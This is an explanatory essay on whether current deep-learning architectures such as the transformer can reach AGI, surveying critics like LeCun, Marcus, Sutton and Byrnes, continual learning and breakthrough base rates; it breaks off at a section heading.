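# Are Deep-Learning Architectures Reaching Their Limits, and How Often Do AI Breakthroughs Arrive?

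## Architectures, breakthroughs and base rates

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a training procedure uses examples to set the adjustable numbers in a neural network, a large arrangement of simple calculations, instead of programmers writing the system's rules. Every large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is built this way. Researchers disagree about whether networks of the present design can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, or whether that would require a fundamental new idea. They also disagree about how long such an idea would take to arrive. Definitions of AGI differ; Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, use one that requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

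A network's architecture is the fixed plan, set before any training, of which computations it performs and how they connect. Almost all LLMs use the transformer architecture, which eight researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Before it, the leading architecture for language was long short-term memory (LSTM). The two differ mainly in how they carry information from one part of a text to another.

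### How a network learns

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The weights (also called parameters) begin as random values, so an untrained network produces noise.

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), includes the sentence "The flights the airline was canceling were full." In training, the network receives the first six words and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of being the seventh. The loss, which measures the error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct word, "were". If that probability was 0.2, the loss is about 1.61; if it was 0.8, the loss is about 0.22.

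An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the calculation to find how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. Gradient descent moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The network then receives the true next word, regardless of what it predicted, and the procedure repeats over an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the word that comes next.

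The example is harder than it looks because the verb has to agree with "flights", but the nearest noun is the singular "airline". A network that relies mostly on nearby words will favour "was".

### The LSTM: one running summary

A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, as its summary of everything so far. At each word it computes a new summary from the old one and the current word:

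hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current word in numerical form, hₜ₋₁ is the previous summary, U and W are tables of weights, and g is the non-linear function. The summary first records that the subject is plural at "flights" and must retain this through four updates ("the", "airline", "was", "canceling") before the network uses it. Jurafsky and Martin note that in practice the summary of a simple recurrent network tends to reflect recent words, partly because the same numbers must both support the current prediction and preserve information for later ones.

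Training has a related problem. For the model to learn that "flights" mattered, the error signal must travel back through the same four steps, and each step multiplies it by some factor. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) explain in *Long Short-Term Memory* why this fails over long distances. If the factors stay below one, the signal shrinks exponentially, and if they stay above one, it grows exponentially. With a factor of 0.5 per step, about 6% of the signal remains after four steps and less than one part in a quadrillion after fifty.

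Their remedy was a memory cell that feeds its own value back to itself with a weight of exactly 1, so that a signal inside it neither fades nor grows. Gates, themselves small trained calculations, control access to the cell. An input gate governs what gets written and an output gate governs when the rest of the network can read it. The version now in textbooks adds a forget gate that erases:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ  and  hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

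Here c is the cell's content, g is the candidate new material, f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. A gate value near 1 lets a number through and a value near 0 blocks it. In the example, a trained LSTM could store "plural subject" at "flights", hold it unchanged past "airline", and output it when the verb is due. On artificial test problems, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's networks bridged gaps of more than 1,000 steps. Real-world success took longer. According to lecture slides from Stanford (2025), LSTMs first achieved state-of-the-art results in 2013–2015, on tasks including speech recognition and translation.

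The LSTM still had two constraints. Its summary of the text has a fixed size however long the text grows, and it must process words in order, finishing word 999 before it starts word 1,000. Graphics processors, the chips developers use to train networks, get their speed from doing many calculations at once, so an LSTM leaves much of their capacity idle.

### The transformer: every position consults the others

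In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed the running summary. A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each word and combines information from these lists directly, through an operation called attention.

For each position the network computes three lists: a query (roughly, what this position is looking for), a key (what it offers to others) and a value (the content it passes on). To update position i, the network compares its query with the key of each position j, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

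score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,  αᵢⱼ = softmax(score),  outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ is large when query and key match. Dividing it by the square root of d, the length of the query and key, keeps the scores in a range where training works, and softmax turns the scores into weights. In the example, the network predicts the seventh word from the position of "canceling". The query there can match the key of "flights", which gives "flights" a large weight and brings in the plural directly. The number of steps does not depend on the distance between the two words. This matters for learning because recurrent networks are harder to train on a decision the more steps it spans, as Uszkoreit (2017), one of the inventors, explained in the blog post *Transformer*.

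A transformer runs several such comparisons in parallel, so that one can track grammatical agreement while another tracks what a pronoun refers to. The original 2017 model ran eight. A small ordinary network then processes each position separately. These two stages form a block, and designers stack many blocks to build a model. The 2017 model had six in its encoder and six in its decoder, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give a range of 12 to 96 or more for language models. When a model generates text, it processes each position using only that position and earlier ones, because the later words do not exist yet.

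The network can process all positions at once during training because the whole text is already available. The larger of the two 2017 models took three and a half days to train on eight processors. It scored 28.4 on a standard English–German translation measure. The best earlier system, which combined several models, scored 26.36 and used more than three times as much training compute (calculation measured in floating-point operations).

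The design also has drawbacks. Attention compares each position in a text with the others, so doubling the text's length quadruples the computation, whereas a recurrent layer's computation only doubles. A transformer has a fixed number of blocks, so it performs a fixed number of successive steps for each word it produces. Theorists have used this to derive formal limits on what it can compute in one pass.

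### Architecture, training, scale and surroundings

That kind of limit belongs to an architecture, but talk of "progress in AI" mixes architecture with the training method, the scale (the amount of compute and data, and the number of parameters), and whatever engineers build around the finished model, such as search tools or a store of notes. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the publication Transformer, reports the same division among the sceptics. Some think the structure of LLMs cannot represent the world as people do, and others blame the way developers train them.

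Training can ease an architectural limit without changing the architecture. After a model has learned to predict text, developers now train it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as programming problems or mathematical proofs, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Models trained this way write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word they write takes another pass through the network, and later passes can read the earlier words. So although the number of steps per word is fixed, a model can take more steps on a problem by writing more words. Khoja and Hiscott contrast GPT-4, which struggled with simple logic puzzles, with later models that reached gold-medal scores at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics after hours of such reasoning. The comparison is suggestive,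 but it doesn't isolate the effect of training, because developers seldom publish the architecture of their newest models and more than the training method may have changed.

The usual example of gains from scale is OpenAI's step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Both were transformers, but GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion and was trained on text from a far larger portion of the internet. Transformer's article treats the result as a step change in performance. Many of GPT-2's failures turned out not to be limits of the transformer architecture, though scaling does not help with a limit that holds at every size.

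The role of the software around a model is easiest to see with memory. An LLM's weights don't change after training, so the network learns nothing lasting from its users. But a program can save notes from one session and add them to the text the model reads at the start of the next, giving the system a record that the network lacks. Khoja and Hiscott call the use of long text windows in place of memory a "capability contortion" that is impractical over weeks or months. They want a dedicated solution, perhaps one that updates the weights. The case for search tools is stronger. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts that models must take without internet access. With a search engine attached, the same network can look for the answer online.

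### Three sizes of advance

Whether AGI needs "a breakthrough" depends on how large an advance has to be to earn the name. Khoja and Hiscott distinguish three sizes.

- **Business-as-usual research and engineering** is incremental work with known methods. They expect it to fix most of what current models do badly, including the processing of speech and other sound, where better-labelled recordings and more effort may be enough.
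- **Standard breakthroughs** are advances about as large as the one that gave OpenAI its first reasoning models in 2024. That advance made new things possible, but within the existing approach: the reasoning models were still LLMs.
- **Paradigm shifts** reshape the field, as the pretrained transformer did. Deep learning itself belongs in this class.

They place continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after release, in the middle category and call it the most uncertain gap they examine.

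The scheme is useful, but it defines its sizes by example rather than by measurement, so people can classify the same event differently. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Paradigm*, argue that even the transformer was a new paradigm within deep learning, not a break with it. They consider it new because it builds some of its transformations from its input text, as when attention weights depend on the words present, whereas a simpler network applies only what training fixed. They concede that earlier architectures had also generated weights while running. On their account, the transformer is a smaller event than deep learning, so a count of paradigm shifts that treats the two as equal mixes events of different sizes.

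### Base rates

Such counts matter because some forecasters use them as base rates. A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, used as a starting estimate of how often it will happen in the future.

Suppose a household wants to know whether its boiler will fail this winter. It could listen to the boiler and guess, or it could ask the neighbours and learn that four of the street's forty boilers failed last winter. That record gives a 10% chance of failure before anyone has looked at the boiler itself. If the boiler is fifteen years old, and three of the street's ten boilers of that age failed, 30% is probably a better starting estimate, although it rests on fewer cases. A rattling noise would be a reason to raise the estimate further.

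AI has had few breakthroughs from which to estimate a base rate. Counting only advances on the scale of deep learning or the transformer leaves a handful of cases with long gaps between them, and including the reasoning models of 2024 shortens those gaps. The past rate also may not hold, because the field now has far more researchers and the remaining ideas may be harder to find. A base rate is still better than no starting point, but the choice of what to count can change the estimate by years.

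### Three views and two questions

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus believe that LLMs will not become AGI however large they grow, and that something new must replace or join them. Khoja and Hiscott believe that the present approach is nearly enough, needing only ordinary research and one standard breakthrough. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, the past pace of discovery gives a substantial chance that one will arrive within a few years.

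They disagree about whether a new idea is needed and, if so, how long it would take. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, according to Transformer's article. People who agree that a new idea is needed can still disagree about the timing. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), is as convinced as LeCun that LLMs lack something basic, but he expects the missing paradigm to need very little training compute, in which case the wait between its discovery and a powerful system could be short.

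## The case that current architectures are not enough

Researchers who doubt that LLMs can become AGI disagree about what would have to change. Yann LeCun would keep deep learning but train networks to predict the physical world instead of text. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wants systems that learn from the results of their own actions. Gary Marcus thinks deep learning alone is too weak and must be combined with methods that use explicit rules. François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, favours a different hybrid. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks the field needs new research more than larger models. Steven Byrnes argues that training a system to imitate cannot teach it to keep learning. Few of these objections are to the transformer itself, which could be part of several of the proposed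 replacements.

Critics often complain that models need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, and that they stop learning once developers release them.

### Predicting the world instead of text

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to build what he calls world models. A world model predicts the state of the world after a given action. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, LeCun explained that a system can use these predictions to plan by considering several actions, predicting the result of each and picking the best. A robot that has to fetch a plate from the bottom of a stack could predict that pulling it out would make the stack crash, and lift the other plates off first.

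His argument that LLMs won't reach human-level intelligence starts with the amount of data in text. In India in February 2026, he estimated that all public internet text comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years, or what people upload to YouTube in half an hour. He concluded that training on text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence, according to *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* in Hindustan Times.

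He also thinks the training method suits text and little else. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word only because its vocabulary is a finite list. Nobody can list the possible next frames of a video, and most of what distinguishes them, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, is both unpredictable and irrelevant. LeCun wants networks that predict an abstract summary of what comes next and leave out such details. He calls his design the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), and Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* points to a 2025 version for video, V-JEPA 2. That system contains transformers, but LeCun wants to replace the training objective and the overall plan of the system more than the transformer's basic block.

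Yann LeCun accepts that LLMs are useful. He told Wired that they are getting very good at writing code, but that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", as reported in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He was slightly milder at a Paris conference in June, where he said better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). In Seoul on 12 October, he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, yet no company has a car that drives itself everywhere. He took this as a sign that language was the easy part compared with the physical world, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

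LeCun's comparison of bytes is weaker than it sounds. By his figures, an LLM that reads all public text gets about as much raw data as a four-year-old has received through the eyes, so the model isn't short of data compared with a child. People blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still develop ordinary human intelligence. Developers also now train many large models on images and sound as well as text. These objections don't rule out the claim that acting in a physical world teaches something that text doesn't, but the slow progress of robots is better evidence for it.

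The report of a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), only partly supports LeCun on this. According to its chapter on embodied AI (AI that controls a body), text leaves out much common sense, but passively watching video doesn't teach a system how to act, so a world model would also need data on actions and their effects. The chapter also finds no intrinsic obstacle, so far, to building embodied agents that perform at human level.

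### Errors that accumulate

LeCun has also made a mathematical argument, which he has presented in talks since 2023. An LLM reads back each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes, so a mistake can affect everything after it. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, that these errors are independent, and that an answer which has left the set never returns. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

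P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate e is 1% per step, an answer of 100 steps is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time, or once in 23,000 answers. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

The algebra is right, but both assumptions are doubtful. Errors are not spread evenly over tokens. In a long proof, most of the words follow almost automatically from a few decisions, so a model that makes those decisions well may write hundreds of tokens with very little risk of error. Models can also correct their errors. A model that writes out a chain of thought can reread a step and reject it, and a model that writes a program can run it and fix it if it fails. If a system makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of them, its uncorrected error rate is 0.1%, and it completes 1,000 steps successfully about 37% of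 the time instead of almost never. If it repairs 99 in 100, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and estimates the length of task, in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR puts this "time horizon" at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added to its chart in May 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its set contains too few tasks that long.

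If each minute of human work counts as one step in LeCun's formula, these numbers imply that GPT-4 failed on about 18% of steps and Mythos Preview on at most 0.07%. So even if errors compound as he describes, the architecture does not fix the error rate e. Developers reduced it by a factor of at least about 250 in roughly three years and, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, did so without abandoning token-by-token generation.

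The formula does not prove that long tasks are out of reach, but it is still useful as a warning about reliability. If failures really arrived at a constant rate, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. Many jobs need 99% or better, so it matters how often a system succeeds as well as how long a task it can sometimes finish.

### Learning from consequences

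Sutton objects to training models to predict text because it teaches them nothing about what happens when somebody acts on the words. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, another reinforcement-learning researcher, proposed agents that learn over long periods from their own actions. The rewards would come from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks, instead of a human rater's opinion of an answer. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that September, Sutton said he does not count predicting the next word as a goal, because the prediction changes nothing outside the system.

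Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake LLMs. His position is easy to misread because his 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that methods that exploit more computation keep beating methods into which researchers build their own knowledge. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) treats the essay as the most programmatic statement of the case for scaling. Sutton himself now thinks the lesson counts partly against LLMs, because they depend on an enormous amount of human knowledge in the form of text.

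Defenders of current methods can reply that developers have already added what Sutton asks for, by training models with reinforcement learning after text prediction. That answers much of the objection in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the results. It is less convincing for work like running a business or treating a patient, where results take months to arrive and many other causes affect them. It also doesn't meet Sutton's other demand, that systems keep learning for as long as they are in use.

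### Rules and symbols

Marcus has the most fundamental objection to deep learning of any of the critics. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in 2019 that recognising statistical patterns is not enough for robust compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A symbolic program has this ability by construction. Its rule for addition, for example, applies to any two numbers, including pairs that nobody has added before. A neural network has to approximate the rule from examples, and it may give wrong answers on cases unlike those it trained on. Marcus wants hybrids, known as neurosymbolic systems, in which a network handles perception and language while a symbolic component stores explicit facts and applies rules to them.

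In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, a July 2025 essay, he claimed that the industry was already moving towards this. Models such as OpenAI's o3 do better when they can write and run computer code, and code is symbolic. An LLM multiplying two 20-digit numbers may get a digit wrong if it uses only its weights, but a one-line program gives the exact product.

If running code counts as the missing symbolic component, Marcus was right that LLMs needed one, but engineers could add it to an ordinary LLM as a tool, so the need for it gives no reason to expect progress to stop. Running code may not count, because the network still determines what to compute and how to interpret the result. In that case, Marcus needs evidence that deeper integration would do better than a model with tools. He does want more than a code interpreter, in particular an explicit and lasting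 record of what the system treats as true.

Many researchers share his general view. In AAAI's survey, 61.8% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system that reasons at human level, and 24.8% put the share at three-quarters or more. The panel's chapter on reasoning doesn't define what half of a system means in practice, so the figures are better read as a measure of sympathy for hybrid systems than as an estimate of how much of a system must be symbolic.

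### Learning from little data

LLMs are far less data-efficient than people, meaning that they learn much less from a given amount of experience. BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, limited entrants to 100 million words because children hear fewer than that by about the age of thirteen. Meta trained the Llama 3 models of 2024 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which is of the order of 100,000 times as much language.

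In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Two systems with the same test score can therefore differ greatly in intelligence if one practised on a million similar problems and the other on five. On this view, a long list of things an LLM can do is weak evidence of intelligence, since developers can increase skill by adding training data. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure skill acquisition by giving a solver a few examples of an unfamiliar rule, though models have since mastered the first version.

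Chollet's remedy, like Marcus's, combines two kinds of method. Gradient descent needs many examples to fit a smooth function. A search through short programs can find a rule from two or three examples, but the number of candidates grows very quickly as programs get longer. Chollet proposes using a neural network to select which programs to try, which would keep the search manageable. He founded a company, Ndea, in 2025 to pursue the idea.

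Sutskever's criticism carries particular weight because he did as much as anyone to make scaling the industry's strategy. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he called the period up to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research, with much bigger computers. He thinks the underlying problem is that models generalise far worse than people. To illustrate this, he described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, only more so, which would explain why they do brilliantly on tests but make baffling mistakes in ordinary work. He believes a better method exists but declined to describe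 it, which makes his position hard to assess beyond the diagnosis. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person is five to twenty years away.

Defenders reply that a fair comparison would set pretraining against both childhood and the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the child's brain. LeCun's teenage driver likewise arrives at the first lesson with sixteen years' practice at seeing, moving and judging speed. After pretraining, LLMs can also pick up a task from a handful of examples in their input, as OpenAI showed with GPT-3 in 2020. Defenders also argue that wasteful training may not matter, because a company trains a model once and can then run millions of copies.

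Sutskever has a good response to the point about evolution. Evolution could have prepared people for vision and movement, which are ancient, but hardly for mathematics or programming, which people also learn from little data. That suggests the human advantage comes from a better general way of learning as well as from inherited knowledge. The economic reply is harder to dismiss, but it applies only to subjects with plenty of data. There may never be a trillion words to train on about a firm's private procedures or a new science, so a system would have to learn these from little data or not at all.

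### Learning after release

That is why continual learning has become perhaps the most discussed objection. Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and Sutskever later agreed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel rejected the excuse that firms are merely slow to adopt new technology. Borrowing a comparison from Byrnes, he argued that skilled immigrants join an economy quickly, without waiting for institutions to adapt, and that an AI that could learn a job as they do would spread quickly too. Patel still expects AGI within a decade or two.

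A neural network stores what it has learned in weights that all its skills share, so training it on something new tends to overwrite something old. Researchers observed this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in small networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large models. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported a second problem in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). Standard networks trained on long sequences of tasks gradually lost the ability to learn new ones, until they did no better than a shallow network. Resetting a small fraction of little-used units during training prevented the decline, so this second problem, at least, has a remedy within deep learning.

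Developers mostly work around the difficulty. They mix old training data with new, or freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights on top, a technique called low-rank adaptation. They also let a model read its own notes. When a long task fills the context window (the text a model can use at once), the model writes a summary and continues from that. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that such methods will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, as models get better at judging which notes matter. In its example, Claude ignores an irrelevant note about an apple, while Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, always mentions it.

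Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely treats continual learning as a matter of managing context. Byrnes thinks this misunderstands the problem. In his 2026 post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. A central example of building new knowledge is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started from random play and became an expert at chess and Go by changing its weights over millions of games against itself. Byrnes says no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a 35-year-old expert.

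Byrnes uses a hypothetical case to examine whether a model could acquire this ability by imitating something that has it. A transformer is trained to predict the next move of a deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned Atari games by trial and error, as the network plays Breakout from its first random moves through a million rounds of improvement. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and it plays on its own as though it were the learner.

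An ideal imitator that could consider every possible computer program would eventually find the deep Q network's own learning algorithm and run it, so it would improve just as the original did. A transformer searches a much narrower space, because training can only find the weights that best match the observed behaviour, and those weights are then fixed. The original learner improved by updating its weights over millions of steps. The frozen copy would have to reproduce the effect of those updates using only the temporary values it computes while processing its input. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice, because the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm would have learned after millions of steps is to run those steps, which is no longer training by imitation.

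He accepts that an LLM can imitate someone who has studied category theory for a month. But he claims it can't imitate the month of study itself in a way that would extend to spending years building a field absent from its training data. He also says none of this shows that LLMs are stupid or can't scale to superintelligence.

One commenter on the post replied that a chain of thought lets a model spread its learning over many passes through the network, and that reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations suited to how it processes text.

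Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which an LLM is trained on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its context window. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. A human student's brain changes as she reads, so she already knows chapter one by the time she reaches chapter five. The LLM's weights stay the same, so for every word it writes, it must work out the whole chain of concepts again within a fixed number of layers. Its own notes don't help, because they are more text in the context window that it must interpret the same way.

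The disagreement is about whether any text could explain a new web of concepts well enough for a frozen network to use it in a single pass. The commenter thinks such a text is plausible for near-future models, though a little less so after the exchange. Nobody has run the experiment. Laskin and colleagues reported in 2022 that a transformer trained on the learning histories of other agents improved at new tasks without any change to its weights. This looks like a direct counterexample, but the tasks were simple and Byrnes is reluctant to take the result at face value.

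A person who spends eight hours in an unfamiliar code base learns a good deal, so a model's success at METR's long tasks could be evidence that it learns as it works too. Byrnes replies that a model that has read billions of lines of code can do such tasks by recombining what it already has. He may be right, but his position is hard to test from outside because he can attribute any success to pretraining. An experiment like the one with linear algebra, in which a whole field is held out of the training data, would provide much fairer evidence for either side.

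If Byrnes is right, the learning procedure has to change so that some program keeps updating the weights after release. That may or may not require a new architecture, and he leaves open whether someone could build such a system around an LLM. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, published one attempt in February 2026, though Byrnes doesn't think it meets his standard. In Sakana's system, a second network reads a document and immediately generates a small adjustment to the LLM's weights.

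Some people at the leading companies expect a solution to continual learning soon. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in August 2025 that the problem was probably less difficult than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any special effort. Transformer's article contrasts these views with that of Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject. Liu says a system that learns as people do would have to gather its own training data from its experiences, work out what problem it is solving, and learn from the result without losing what it already knew. According to the article, nobody had yet demonstrated this.

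The defenders' stronger argument may be the more modest one, that a system could do most economically valuable work, and perhaps most AI research, with the knowledge it already has plus good notes. The commenter who debated Byrnes applied this argument to AI research, where statistics, computer science and machine learning supply well-developed concepts and many easy improvements remain. Whether such a system would count as AGI depends on the definition. Like most people, it would fail a definition that requires the ability to found a new science.

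### What AI researchers said in 2025

People who say these doubts are widespread usually cite the survey in AAAI's March 2025 report, in which 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

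It is less clear how many people the 76% represents. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and slightly over 55% chose reasoning while 31% chose embodied AI. If the AGI questions were also optional, the 76% comes from only some of the respondents, and people with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to answer.

The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, is narrower than the survey question, which covered all current approaches but asked only about scaling them up. Somebody who expects AGI from today's methods plus a few years of ordinary research could have answered "unlikely" without believing that a paradigm shift is necessary. A separate question came closer to Marcus's view. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the vast majority of respondents said neural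 networks alone would not be enough to match or surpass human intelligence.

The panel worked between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, when reasoning models were new. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the month before the report came out, had a METR time horizon of about one hour. A little over a year later, the early Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The respondents may not have changed their minds, since the ability to complete longer software tasks doesn't rebut Byrnes's or LeCun's arguments. But the survey records what a mostly academic group thought about the systems of early 2025, so it can't show what they would say about those of late 2026.

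## The case that current architectures are enough

Khoja and Hiscott expect today's approach to reach AGI with ordinary research and one standard breakthrough, so they don't rely on scaling alone either. They reached this view by listing the abilities of a well-educated adult, finding where models fall short, and judging how large an advance would close each gap.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

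The list comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). Khoja and Marcus are both among the paper's 33 authors, so people can share a definition of AGI and still disagree about how close it is. Marcus has since argued from ten requirements of his own, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticized him for it in September 2026.

The paper adapts Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of human test scores. People who do well on one memory test, for example, tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method, uses such patterns to group many narrow skills into a few broad abilities. The paper's definition weights ten abilities at 10% each and counts a score of 100% as AGI.

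| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | What Khoja and Hiscott think would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Not assessed (already strong) |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | No gap left |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | No gap left |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | Ordinary engineering |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Ordinary engineering |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | A standard breakthrough |
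| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | Ordinary engineering |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | Ordinary engineering |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | Ordinary engineering |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | Ordinary engineering |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

Long-term memory storage is the paper's name for continual learning. A tester might ask a model to summarise the ending of a draft novel it was shown the day before. Retrieval covers how fluently a model recalls what it learned in training and whether it invents facts. GPT-5 earned all its retrieval points for fluency and none of the four available for avoiding invention.

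The total depends on choices that others could make differently, such as giving auditory processing and speed the same weight as mathematics and reasoning. The average also hides weak spots, and Khoja and Hiscott themselves write that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, adds that this definition measures breadth across subjects and does not require a system to transfer its skills to unfamiliar conditions. A model could therefore score 100% without satisfying Chollet or Sutskever, who care most about how well a system handles what it has not practised.

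### From gaps to a forecast

The evidence that ordinary engineering will be enough varies by ability, and it is good for spatial reasoning. On part of Apple's SPACE test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, closing about 60% of the gap to the human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, the same two models went from 38.8% to 59.7%, still below the human average.

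Khoja and Hiscott argue that when models seem to reason poorly, the cause is often poor visual perception. Top models do worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test, when given the images, but they score 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when given written descriptions of the same puzzles. An engineer also found that enlarging a visual puzzle, without changing its logic, made models much worse at it.

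Physical intuition is harder to put in the same category. Meta's IntPhys 2 tests whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. In 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott would not be surprised if ordinary engineering brought large gains, because general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. But scores on this test, unlike those on SPACE, showed no rising trend to extrapolate, and LeCun says this ability needs a new approach.

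Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with a score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in these numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues list no model after GPT-5 on the definition's website, so there are no official scores for newer models to check this against.

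The forecast depends heavily on continual learning. Fully closing every other gap would bring the total to 90%, so a score above 95% requires more than half of the ten points for long-term memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. Khoja's 50% forecast for 2028 therefore implies at least a 50% chance that someone largely solves continual learning by then, and a higher chance if any other gap might remain.

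The claim that this will take only a standard breakthrough is the weak step, because nobody can measure an advance before somebody makes it. Khoja and Hiscott point out that the leading companies are now working on the problem and that Amodei sees many promising ideas close to existing methods. Those are good reasons to expect a serious attempt, but weaker evidence about how hard the problem is.

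People have both underestimated and overestimated how large an advance an AI problem would require. In 1966 the MIT researcher Seymour Papert planned to have students build a significant part of a visual system over a single summer, and it took decades before computers could reliably recognise everyday objects. LeCun and Marcus, by contrast, thought reasoning would require a different kind of system, but in 2024 OpenAI greatly improved an LLM's reasoning by training it further. Continual learning could resemble either case. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for more than 35 years, which suggests the problem is hard, but multi-step reasoning was also an old problem before further training improved it.

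### Amodei's argument from fallen walls

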